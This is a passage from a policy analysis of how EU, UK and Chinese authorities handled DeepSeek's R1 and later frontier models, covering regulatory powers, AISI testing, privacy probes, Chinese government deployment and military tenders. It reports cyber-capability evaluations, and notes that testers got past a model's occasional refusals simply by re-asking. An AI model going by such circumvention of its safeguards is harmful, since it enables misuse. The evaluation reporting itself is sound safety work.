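In spring 2026 another model, Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, raised doubts about whether the Office could do its job. Mythos is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and MEPs feared that attackers would use models like it against hospitals and banks. Unlike R1, which anyone could download, Mythos was available only to users Anthropic approved. The Czech MEP Markéta Gregorová wanted the EU to obtain access "at any cost", and Anthropic later offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

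A parliamentary committee debated the model on 6 May, and Anthropic declined to attend. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the committee that from August the Commission would be able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. In extreme cases, it could also restrict a model's availability in Europe. Leïla Chaibi, a French MEP, asked whether these powers would be enough for open models that developers, including some in China, might produce within six to twelve months.

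R1 had raised Chaibi's question a year earlier, and Sioli's list was not a good answer to it. A restriction could make DeepSeek or another developer withdraw its official files, but it could not recall the copies. The Act has one measure that could help before release. A developer must estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. In principle, the Office could then ask about the risks while the weights were still private. But this depends on a company in Hangzhou or Beijing notifying the Commission about a model it has barely started to train, and the requirement does not cover an efficient model that stays below the threshold.

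Virkkunen was more confident in a full parliamentary debate on 19 May. She accepted that new models were making sophisticated attacks much easier and that more would come from other parts of the world, but said that existing EU law, once fully implemented, gave the Commission the tools it needed. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* reports that the main political groups wanted a new strategy and more investment in European AI. Elena Kountoura, a Greek MEP, argued that models that can carry out cyberattacks should not be freely accessible without supervision. If such models were open-weight, this would mean banning their release, which the AI Act does not do.

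Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked the Commission how many of its officials worked on advanced models. According to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), Virkkunen replied that it employed more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Three days later, McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The figures may count different groups, and it is unclear how many of the 38 can test a model themselves.

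By any of these counts, the Office has a few dozen specialists to deal with every leading developer in the world. It has invited outside experts to bid for technical work on AI safety, including testing AI agents, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its evaluations. Criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement still continued into October, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

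A small team could have done useful work on R1 from the start. METR's quick evaluation gave governments better evidence about the model's capabilities than anything the AI Office has published. More staff would still help with companies that reveal little about their models.

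## The UK's response

In the UK, ministers responded to R1 before any regulator did. They advised people to be careful, declined to ban the app, and later said that the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government laboratory, would test models like R1. The government had set up AISI in November 2023 to find out what the most advanced models can do and how dangerous they are. The UK therefore already had a public body to examine models' capabilities when R1 came out, whereas the EU's AI Office did not get that mandate until August 2025.

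### Advice instead of a ban

On 28 January 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, discussed DeepSeek on The News Agents, a British podcast. He said people needed to "make their own choices about this right now" because the government had not had time to understand it fully. He also called this a good reason to warn against it. He praised DeepSeek's scientists and wanted Britain to do similar work, but pointed out that the model had censorship built in. He had not downloaded the app and did not plan to. He would not say whether the UK was investigating DeepSeek, only that the government routinely looked into such advances.

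UK officials were monitoring for national security threats to data and said they would not hesitate to act if one emerged, according to The Guardian's *Experts urge caution over use of Chinese AI DeepSeek* (2025).

Feryal Clark, the AI minister, gave much the same advice that Friday, the day after Italy's order. In an interview reproduced in Claims Journal's *UK Warns DeepSeek Users of Data Risks But Won’t Ban It Yet*, she called downloading the app "a personal choice" and told users to find out how DeepSeek would use their data. She said she would not download it herself. Officials were privately asking businesses to be careful about what they shared with DeepSeek and other Chinese AI apps, in case the Chinese state obtained it.

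The UK had been stricter with TikTok, which it had fined and banned from government phones. Claims Journal notes that Keir Starmer's government wanted better relations with China to help the economy grow. This may have made a ban on DeepSeek less attractive, but no minister gave it as a reason.

Kyle and Clark both talked about DeepSeek as an app that people might put on their phones. Letting users decide whether to use it is reasonable for privacy, since most of the data at risk is their own, but not for frontier AI risk, where the person who downloads the model may want to do harm.

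On the day of Kyle's interview, a member of Parliament or peer asked the Foreign Office about DeepSeek's links to the Chinese Communist Party, its censorship, and its capabilities for "military use and political interference". Baroness Chapman, a Foreign Office minister, answered on 10 February in *Artificial Intelligence* (Chapman, 2025). She repeated that using DeepSeek was a personal choice and warned that users' data would go to China. She added that the UK supported freedom of expression and expected companies to be open about their models, but she did not mention military use.

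### The Munich speech and AISI's new name

Kyle also called for "western, liberal, democratic" leadership in AI. He returned to the theme on 14 February in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that success depended on "the democratic world rallying together". He mentioned DeepSeek once, citing it after ChatGPT as the latest example of how suddenly AI can advance. Later in the speech he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

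Besides the speech, the government explained the change in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. On 24 February, Kyle (2025) also wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee about it and made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*. None of these three documents mentions DeepSeek or R1. Kyle said AISI was renamed because the new name better reflected its focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also said that AISI's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

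The renaming was therefore probably unrelated to R1. Apart from the passing mention in the speech, the only evidence of a link is that Kyle announced the new name 25 days after the model's release. A link is also less likely because his main criticism of the model in January had been its censorship, and he now said that AISI would not look into freedom of speech.

R1 is more likely to have influenced another part of the speech. Kyle said American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but that the UK had to scrutinise all models, so he had instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing them "wherever they come from, open or closed". AISI's testing had relied on partnerships with the leading AI companies, and R1 was the obvious example of a powerful model from a company outside that group. Kyle did not name R1 at this point, so the connection is an inference.

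He also set limits on how AISI's results would be used. AISI would share them with allies, but the government could not discuss them in public. The testing was "not a barrier to market access", so a company could sell or give away its model in Britain without AISI's approval.

### The answer on national security

Two days before the speech, a member of the House of Lords had asked what assessment the government had made of the risk DeepSeek posed to national security. Lord Vallance replied for Kyle's department on 26 February, writing in a single sentence that AISI examines what advanced AI can do, including open models and foreign ones, and whether it could threaten the country's security (Vallance, 2025, *National Security*).

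Vallance's answer restates Kyle's instruction from Munich as a description of what AISI does. It would have been true even if nobody at AISI had run R1. The question was about an assessment of DeepSeek, but Vallance did not say whether one existed, whether AISI had started one, or when it might finish.

But Vallance did refer the question to the right body, one that tests what models can do. His seems to have been the only public answer in the UK or the EU to do so in the first weeks after the release. The others dealt with where data went and who could read it. Chapman had referred to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) 16 days earlier, but the difference may only reflect the different departments and questions, since the two bodies work together.

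### Whether AISI tested R1

AISI probably tested R1, but it has not confirmed this. The best evidence is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which mentions internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025. R1 came out then and was one of the best such models in the world, so it would have been strange to leave it out. But AISI does not name the models, and it could have tested one of DeepSeek's later releases from that year instead.

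The models in those tests were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released six to ten months earlier. METR's public estimate of the gap, from March 2025 and based on different tasks, was seven months. If AISI's tests included R1, the result supports the view that R1 added little to what hackers could already get from other models.

AISI published none of this at the time. Its first public analysis of trends across its tests, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, appeared in December 2025 and covers more than 30 systems without labelling any model or company. The report puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, based on two outside sources. The four-month figure comes from a set of general benchmarks run by the firm Artificial Analysis, and the eight-month figure comes from METR's tasks. AISI had itself measured the gap in cyber abilities in 2025, but did not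 publish its figure until July 2026.

Until the December report, AISI had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, as it explains in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI has good reasons for some secrecy. It withholds the details of its most sensitive tests so that nobody can misuse them, and some companies that let it test models before release might stop if it published embarrassing results. The second reason does not apply to R1, which AISI could download without asking DeepSeek. A government can evidently publish an evaluation that names R1, since AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, did so through NIST.

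The lack of published AISI findings on R1 matters most for biology, where public evidence about the model is thinnest. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a live virus, using either leading AI models or the internet alone. The odds of producing a workable plan were 4.7 times higher for those who had the models, which AISI does not name. AISI also reports that models first produced workable laboratory instructions for such experiments in late 2024, shortly before R1's release. Whether R1 could do so was therefore an important question in January 2025. AISI was unusually well placed to answer it, but any answer it reached is not public.

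AISI's first published results for a named DeepSeek model seem to be those for V4-Pro, in the July 2026 study. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from exercises for people with little security training to work for experts with ten years' experience. V4-Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. It occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round this simply by asking again a few times.

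V4-Pro was weaker at longer attacks. AISI has built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at cyber tasks. But at the developers' advertised prices, one run cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5. An attacker could make around 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, though this would help only if some got past the steps where V4-Pro usually fails.

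### What AISI could have done with a bad result

Even if AISI had found in February 2025 that R1 was dangerous, it could not have ordered anyone to act. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) explains that developers work with AISI voluntarily, that AISI has no statutory power, and that British regulators cannot prevent the release of a model they consider too risky.

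Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the Commons science committee found in 2024 that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. AISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test R1, but it could not download the model before the public could.

AISI could still have warned ministers, allied governments and the NCSC. Ministers could then have asked Microsoft to take down its hosted copy, or Hugging Face to stop offering the files. AISI's 2025 article *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread even though nobody can undo its release. But both companies could have refused, and the government would have found it hard to persuade them, or the public, without discussing the test results it had said it would keep private.

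The article is more useful as advice to developers. It lists about a dozen ways to reduce the risk from open-weight models and identifies two as especially important. One is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI found this more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. A few dozen training examples can undo current post-training defences in minutes. The other measure is an audit in which outside testers can modify the model, as an attacker would, before the developer decides whether to release it.

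Both have to happen before release. British law did not require DeepSeek to do either, and its same-day release of R1's weights left no time for an audit.

AISI had slightly more time with a later Chinese model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on AISI's simulated network, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once given initial access, though real networks often have active defenders and the simulation had none.

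This was much faster and more open than anything AISI did about R1. The public had an assessment of a named Chinese model four days before the deadline for releasing its weights, but Moonshot AI could still release the weights regardless of the results.

### The privacy regulator

The UK kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces it. Like Italy's Garante, the ICO did not have to wait for a lead authority in another country, but it was slower than the Garante to question DeepSeek.

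On 31 January 2025 someone asked the ICO for copies of any requests it had sent DeepSeek about the company's legal basis for training AI on personal data or about its data-protection impact assessments, which are a company's own analyses of privacy risks. The ICO replied on 19 February that it had none, because it had not contacted DeepSeek on either subject by 31 January (ICO, 2025). By then the Garante had issued its order.

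The ICO wrote to DeepSeek at some point in the following weeks. *DeepSeek under scrutiny by UK privacy watchdog over data concerns* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 24 February that the ICO had asked the company how it protected the data of UK residents, and called this an investigation. An ICO spokesperson quoted in Decision Marketing's *ICO seeks answers from DeepSeek as privacy fears grow* described it more modestly, saying the ICO had written to DeepSeek "requesting information on its approach to data protection for UK residents" and would "not shy away from taking action" if organisations failed in their duties. There seems to be no public record of DeepSeek's answer or of any action by the ICO since.

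### The cyber centre and government devices

The NCSC is the government's technical authority on cyber security. Chapman advised the public to read its guidance and said that it was "able to assess technologies", but that she could not comment on individual cases, so she did not say whether it had examined DeepSeek. Five months later NÚKIB, the Czech agency, published the reasons for its warning and its estimate of how likely the threat was, which gave companies much more information. The NCSC also contributed indirectly, since AISI draws on its expertise when it studies how attackers might use AI.

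When MPs asked whether the government would ban DeepSeek from its own devices, ministers repeatedly said that existing rules were enough. In *Government Departments*, Oppong-Asare (2025) answered for the Cabinet Office on 11 February that staff should use only "corporately assured" generative AI tools (those their organisation has checked) to process government information. On 3 March, when an MP asked about Australia's ban, Oppong-Asare added that security and technology teams must approve any app before staff download it onto a government device.

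Other departments gave similar answers later that month. The Foreign Office's answer shares whole sentences with the Cabinet Office's (West, 2025, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*). When an MP asked whether the Ministry of Defence had banned DeepSeek, the ministry would not comment on specific details (Eagle, 2025, *Ministry of Defence*).

An approval rule is arguably better than a ban on one product, because it also covers later Chinese chatbots and unsafe American ones. But it depends on everyone applying it in the same way, and at first they apparently did not. In the week after R1 caused a fall in technology shares, the Scottish Government said it had "no restrictions" on staff using DeepSeek and that they could download the app onto government devices. FutureScot's *No restrictions on staff use of DeepSeek says Scottish Government* reports that the government believed this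 was in line with UK policy. The app could not access official data on those devices, but this did not protect information that staff typed into the chatbot from memory.

Like most of the device bans in EU countries, these rules deal with the DeepSeek service and not with the weights.

### Whether testing and advice were enough

The government has a good defence of its restraint. R1 turned out to add little danger from hacking or autonomous action, and nobody could recall its weights. Italy's order against the service seems to have barely affected Italians' access to the website, so a similar British order might also have achieved little. Advising users and testing the model took few resources and left British companies free to build on R1, as Kyle plainly wanted.

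Ministers did not know how dangerous R1 was when they chose this approach. Kyle told people to decide for themselves because the government had not yet had time to understand the model, and METR's public results came five weeks later. AISI's private tests may have shown that his response was proportionate, but Parliament and the public could not see the results.

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues for giving a public body more power. The committee praises AISI's research but stresses that AISI "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that a company will report an accident, or that anyone will act if AISI and the company disagree about a model's safety.

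Such powers would work better on OpenAI or Anthropic than on DeepSeek. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction make most of the leading models, and that open-weight models are hard to control once released. A power to halt deployment might have let the government remove R1 from cloud services in Britain, but attackers abroad could still have used downloaded copies against a British hospital.

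Testing and advice were a roughly proportionate response to R1, though AISI should have published at least a short assessment. The approach is much harder to defend as a permanent one, because the government would have no way to respond if a test found that the next open-weight model was dangerous.

AISI did not own R1's frontier risk under this reference's definition. It had the mandate to assess the model's capabilities, and Kyle answered for the institute in Parliament. AISI probably tested R1, but it published nothing about the model and had no power to restrict it. Kyle and his colleagues could have asked Parliament for that power, but in February 2025 he assured companies that AISI's tests would not keep them out of the market.

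### Proposals for new powers in late 2026

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, wants the regulator to have strong sanctions and some high-risk systems to need advance approval. Its main concerns are discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge AI decisions about them. A bill based on those concerns could still leave out a model like R1, whose main long-term risk is what unknown users might do with it. But the committee also wants to make developers responsible for preventing harm, which current law mostly leaves to the organisations that use their systems.

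*Guardrails for growth*, published two months later, more directly addresses the problem that R1 raised. The committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to obtain a model for testing or to halt its deployment. Another is the lack of safeguards for "irreversible release", which is what DeepSeek did when it published R1's weights. The committee also warns that Chinese open-weight models could spread widely through the British economy because they are cheap and easy to access.

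Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced his own plans to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees, on 30 November. He read out part of a letter that AISI had written to him the day before, which said that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though AISI was highly uncertain about this (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined.

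The Prime Minister said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He also wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would commit them to human control of AI, openness about risks and accidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors". The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing advanced models, cyber defences and protecting public services, but the announcement does not specify AISI's share.

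The new committee makes the prime minister personally answerable for AI policy, which nobody at that level was when R1 came out. It gives AISI no legal powers. Burnham asked the AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent tests, so their cooperation is still voluntary.

Burnham's wish to keep AI from bad actors is also hard to reconcile with the release of open-weight models, which the announcement does not mention. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend and planned to call the head of OpenAI, but the announcement names no Chinese developer. China belongs to the G20, so Britain's presidency will at least give him a chance to raise the subject with the government that has authority over DeepSeek.

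## How the Chinese state promoted R1

Chinese cities were installing R1 on their own computers while European governments were still deciding whether their staff could use DeepSeek's app. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a count of 72 provincial and city governments that had deployed DeepSeek by early March 2025. Some told their officials to use it when making decisions. China's leaders publicly honoured DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, but they do not seem to have ordered anyone to use his model.

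### Liang's two invitations

DeepSeek released R1 around noon on 20 January 2025. According to Geopolitechs, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, then went straight to Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing, for a symposium with Premier Li Qiang. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025) explains that Li wanted comments on his draft Government Work Report, the yearly statement of the government's plans. The other guests included bankers, a robotics expert and a world champion gymnast. Liang was the only guest from a company that makes large language models.

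R1 had been public for only a few hours, so officials must have decided to invite Liang before its release, probably because of V3, which had come out in December. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* described the invitation as a sign that policymakers at the highest level had officially noticed the company. Such invitations are rare for AI companies. The next guest was the head of MiniMax, a year later, according to Yicai's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

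On 17 February President Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs in Beijing. It was the first such high-level meeting since 2018, and technology companies had a larger share of the seats than they did then, as Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025) reported. Six executives spoke, including the heads of Huawei and the carmaker BYD. Liang attended but did not speak.

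Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) called the meeting a "symbolic" end to China's crackdown on technology companies, which in practice had ended years earlier. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, thinks Xi also wanted to show that private companies were behind China's progress in chips, AI and robotics, and to encourage them to invest. The meeting made DeepSeek a politically safe supplier for local officials, though it did not oblige anyone to choose it. According to *AI juggernaut*, a magazine article from mid-2025, Xi's televised handshake with Liang made even grandparents keen to try chatbots.

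### From one district to 72 governments

The first local governments adopted R1 before Xi's meeting. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, had R1 running on its government network by 10 February, three weeks after the release, according to Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025). It could move quickly because it had already launched 34 AI applications since 2024, using other Chinese models. Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025) says the system supports over 20,000 civil servants. That seems to be the number with access, and the newspaper does not say how many used it.

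Another Shenzhen district, Futian, introduced 70 "AI employees" on 18 February. These software assistants combine DeepSeek's model with local documents and cover 240 kinds of administrative work, including drafting documents, answering the public and attracting investment. Six weeks later, Shenzhen Daily reported on the city government's website that they had cut the time for reviewing documents by 90% and raised the accuracy of handling public requests from 70% to 95%. The newspaper did not explain how these figures were measured.

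Guangzhou, the capital of the same province, also put DeepSeek on its network. The city said that callers to its public hotline now waited 43% less time and that the system sent 97% of calls to the right place (Jiang, Li and Yuan, 2025, *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech*). But much of the improvement may have nothing to do with DeepSeek, because Guangzhou had installed it only recently and had also upgraded the hotline with other new technology.

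By 17 February at least eight cities had announced that they were using DeepSeek. On 15 February, officials in Zhengzhou, a city of more than ten million people, attended a class on it. The city's Communist Party secretary, An Wei, told them to master "AI models such as DeepSeek" and use AI to support their decisions. Officials in Laibin, in the southern region of Guangxi, were given similar instructions on 18 February. According to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI*, nobody had previously urged Chinese officials to use a specific model for decisions.

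City leaders gave these instructions in a handful of speeches. TRT World's *China adopts DeepSeek artificial intelligence in local governments, ports* (2025) made them sound like national policy by reporting that "China has asked local officials" to consult the chatbot.

Most of the early uses were also more modest than "decision-making" suggests. Zhengzhou Evening News (2025) reported that staff in the city's high-tech zone used DeepSeek on 20 February to help an entrepreneur register a company. On 4 March, Beijing's city government launched an "AI civil servant" that advises businesses on registration and forms. Guiyang, in the south-west, connected DeepSeek to its emergency dispatch system, where it can recommend first aid. This was a bigger risk, because a wrong recommendation could be fatal. A city official said the connection could help save lives.

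The count of 72 comes from Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank. Another Chinese estimate from around the same time counted over 100 "government units", which probably includes individual departments, so the two do not necessarily conflict. Neither estimate measures how much anyone used the systems.

### How an office runs R1 on its own network

Most of the governments with published details did not rely on the DeepSeek service. They ran the weights on their *government extranet*, a private network that connects public bodies. This takes three steps:

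1. Technicians copy the weights onto servers in a data centre that the government controls. R1's 671 billion weights take up about one byte each, or 671 gigabytes in all. Chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, a common size in 2025, can hold the model only if there are at least nine of them, plus some spare memory for the text the model is working on.
2. They load the office's own rules, forms and past cases into a searchable store. When someone asks a question, a program finds the relevant passages and adds them to it, so the model can answer from local documents without further training.
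3. Staff use the model through their normal office software. Their questions and its answers stay on the network.

Zhengzhou University's supercomputing centre installed the full R1 model on 19 February, and the city's high-tech zone did so two days later. Offices with less equipment could buy a machine with a DeepSeek model already on it. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported that Lenovo had shipped more than a thousand of these, that prices started at 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), and that installation took hours. A machine at that price almost certainly runs one of the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. An announcement that a government had "deployed DeepSeek" could therefore mean the full R1 or something much weaker.

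The MIT licence allowed governments to use R1 without a contract with DeepSeek. Chen Geng, an official at Guangzhou's data administration, said that DeepSeek's openness made it easier for provinces, cities and counties to start using AI. DeepSeek probably had too few staff to set up the systems for dozens of governments.

Local copies also kept official information away from DeepSeek. Tsinghua University's training slides (2025) recommend running the full-size model on the government extranet so that sensitive data stays there. Chinese officials evidently shared Czech officials' reluctance to send files to DeepSeek's servers. But local copies lack DeepSeek's safety filter, so each office had to arrange its own checks on the model's answers to the public.

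### State companies, hospitals and universities

According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, major state-owned companies and local governments sped up DeepSeek projects despite heavy debts. By 20 February, three large ports had adopted the model or planned to. One, Ningbo-Zhoushan, said it was using DeepSeek to recognise and track cargo, vehicles and customs seals. R1 can read only text, so other software must have handled the image recognition, and DeepSeek's contribution was probably smaller than the announcement implied.

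By June 2025, 48 of China's top 100 hospitals had deployed DeepSeek models. A hospital at Shenzhen University was building a system to combine clinical care, research and management. Several universities added R1 to their teaching systems at the start of the spring term.

### Central signal and local competition

There is some evidence of direction from Beijing. The March 2025 Government Work Report called for the wide use of large AI models, which the annual report had not mentioned before. This was part of AI+, a national initiative to bring AI into the rest of the economy. The National Supercomputing Network, a science ministry project, had been offering DeepSeek's models online since early February. Quanzhou, a city in Fujian province, opened its DeepSeek plan by citing the AI strategy of the Party and the State Council.

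But Quanzhou's plan (2025) cites no instruction to use DeepSeek, and Thome wrote in late March that the central government had not announced whether it would adopt the model itself. The Carnegie Endowment describes AI+ at that stage as a "policy meme", a rallying cry that made it easier for people across the Chinese system to find money and staff for AI. It did not yet assign tasks to particular ministries. Provincial leaders had their own reasons to act, since they wanted to attract investment and show their competence. They had similarly rushed to buy AI after the 2017 national AI plan.

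The order of events also points to local initiative. Longgang installed R1 a week before Xi met Liang and about a month before the Work Report. Shenzhen had already offered up to 50 million yuan a year in December 2024, before R1's release, to encourage new uses of AI, including in public services, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025).

A signal from above is closer to an order in China than in Europe, because local leaders depend on their superiors for promotion. An official in Zhengzhou whose Party secretary praised DeepSeek by name had little choice about adopting it. Still, a central order would have required a ministry to choose R1 and take responsibility for the choice. Instead, each city decided for itself, often after seeing another city adopt it.

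Beijing gave more detailed instructions in October 2025, about eight months after the rush began. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the national planning agency, encourage departments to use AI for tasks from paperwork to disaster warnings, but do not name a model. They tell departments to avoid "blind pursuit of technological leadership" and "redundant or ineffective construction". Under the guidelines, county governments should normally share the models of the government above them instead of installing their own. These instructions were almost certainly a reaction to what local governments had done that spring.

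### Doubts inside China

Chinese commentators had made similar criticisms months earlier. Li, Ruan and Wu, researchers at an institute linked to People's Daily Online, wrote that some places were adopting DeepSeek on the principle of "you have it, so I'll have it too", and that a few had exaggerated the results. Some local governments had bought expensive equipment without working out what they needed it for. In one case, AI greatly shortened part of an approval process, but the office had to hire people to check its work and ended up spending more than before. The gains reported in Shenzhen do not account for any such costs.

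They blamed some of this on officials' wish for quick political achievements. They also warned of leaks, system failures, and hallucinations in answers about government policy, which could mislead people and damage trust. They end the article by advertising the institute's own customer-service system as more reliable, so they had something to gain from these warnings. The October guidelines nevertheless repeat several of them.

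Shanghai Observer's commentary on "AI civil servants" (2025) was more concerned with the residents who use public services. It quoted a member of the city's legislature who said that residents flooded the public hotline with calls because real people still answered it. It also described a clerk who insisted on seeing a couple's original marriage certificate because the office's computer system would not accept the digital version, even though the household register already proved that they were married. DeepSeek did not cause that problem, but the commentary warned that more automation could lead to more cases like it.

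Thome found no widespread reports of government services breaking down because of AI in the first two months, though many ordinary users complained that DeepSeek's own servers were busy. Shenzhen's government told residents that it had tested the model rigorously and that human staff were still available around the clock.

The critics accepted that government should use AI and objected mainly to the haste. They worried about what could go wrong inside the offices that used R1. Like the European privacy authorities, they did not discuss whether the model could help someone outside those offices carry out an attack.

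### Military and police use

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, publishes some of its requests to suppliers, and several groups have searched them for mentions of DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of documents over six months that explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. That is a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters saw a dozen tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival family of models.

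The tenders cover quite varied work. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a *cyber range*, a practice network for attack and defence, that could connect to DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In August another unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) also describes requests for software to control groups of unmanned vehicles and to support "psychological attack" and propaganda.

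A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy, not whether anyone delivered the system or whether it worked. McFaul and Bresnick say that their documents cannot support general claims about how widely the PLA has adopted AI. METR's results also give reason to doubt that R1 would have been very good at attacking networks by itself.

Two committees of the US Congress, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, returned to the subject in a November 2026 report. They cite a 10 July purchase notice for a cyber range. It contains the same two phrases as the Anhui tender, so it may belong to the same project. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reported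 that the military "is actively using" it in exercises, which a purchase notice cannot show.

Some Chinese companies and universities have announced finished products. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that it said could drive itself on support missions at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Reuters could not verify the university's claim or establish whether all the products it had read about existed.

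Cheung and Lau report that military researchers have their own concerns about unstable answers, overly aggressive choices of target, and tests too small to prove much. Experts at an army artillery academy considered R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles and preferred the "more compact" V3, but the two models are the same size. Either the experts meant one of the smaller models, or they were not very familiar with the model they recommended.

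In June 2025 a senior State Department official made a more serious allegation, which the tenders do not prove. Speaking anonymously to Reuters, the official said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services, and that this went beyond the military's use of the open models (*DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*). According to the official, the company had served military research institutions and passed user information to China's surveillance system, and its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry. Reuters could not verify the records. China's defence ministry called the story a "slander and smear" (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*), but its brief reply did not address the details.

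Even 150 mentions would be little evidence that DeepSeek was willing, because the PLA can download the weights like anyone else and have a contractor do the rest. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that builds computers around Huawei's chips. To prove the allegation, Washington would have to show dealings between DeepSeek and the military, and it does not seem to have published evidence of any. The congressional committees did report signs of such dealings at a competitor, Zhipu. They had "moderate confidence" that repeated visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people linked to a military cyber unit indicated a channel between the company and the unit, though they did not know what the visitors discussed.

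Police forces have tried using DeepSeek to combine case files, write incident reports and advise officers on the street. Cheung and Lau say most of these projects are still pilots and that the police mainly use the model to draft documents. Chinese police journals also describe DeepSeek analysing faces and crowds on surveillance video. R1 could do this only with other software that turned the images into text, so some of these articles probably describe what their writers hope for.

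### Whether the deployments lasted

Nobody seems to have followed up on the 72 governments' systems. The first craze was over by mid-2025, according to *AI juggernaut*, and many users still complained about hallucinations.

Qwen has since overtaken DeepSeek among developers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 people had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen models, the largest such family on Hugging Face. That count reflects the choices of developers worldwide and may be a poor guide to what a district office in Shenzhen runs. June 2026 slides on the Fujian government's website list DeepSeek's R1 and V3 next to newer Qwen models, which at least suggests that officials there were hearing about both.

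There is better evidence about the Chinese military, which seems never to have relied on DeepSeek alone. It asked for Zhipu's models in October 2024, before R1 came out. In January 2026 it wanted servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. It has also looked at models from MiniMax and Moonshot AI.

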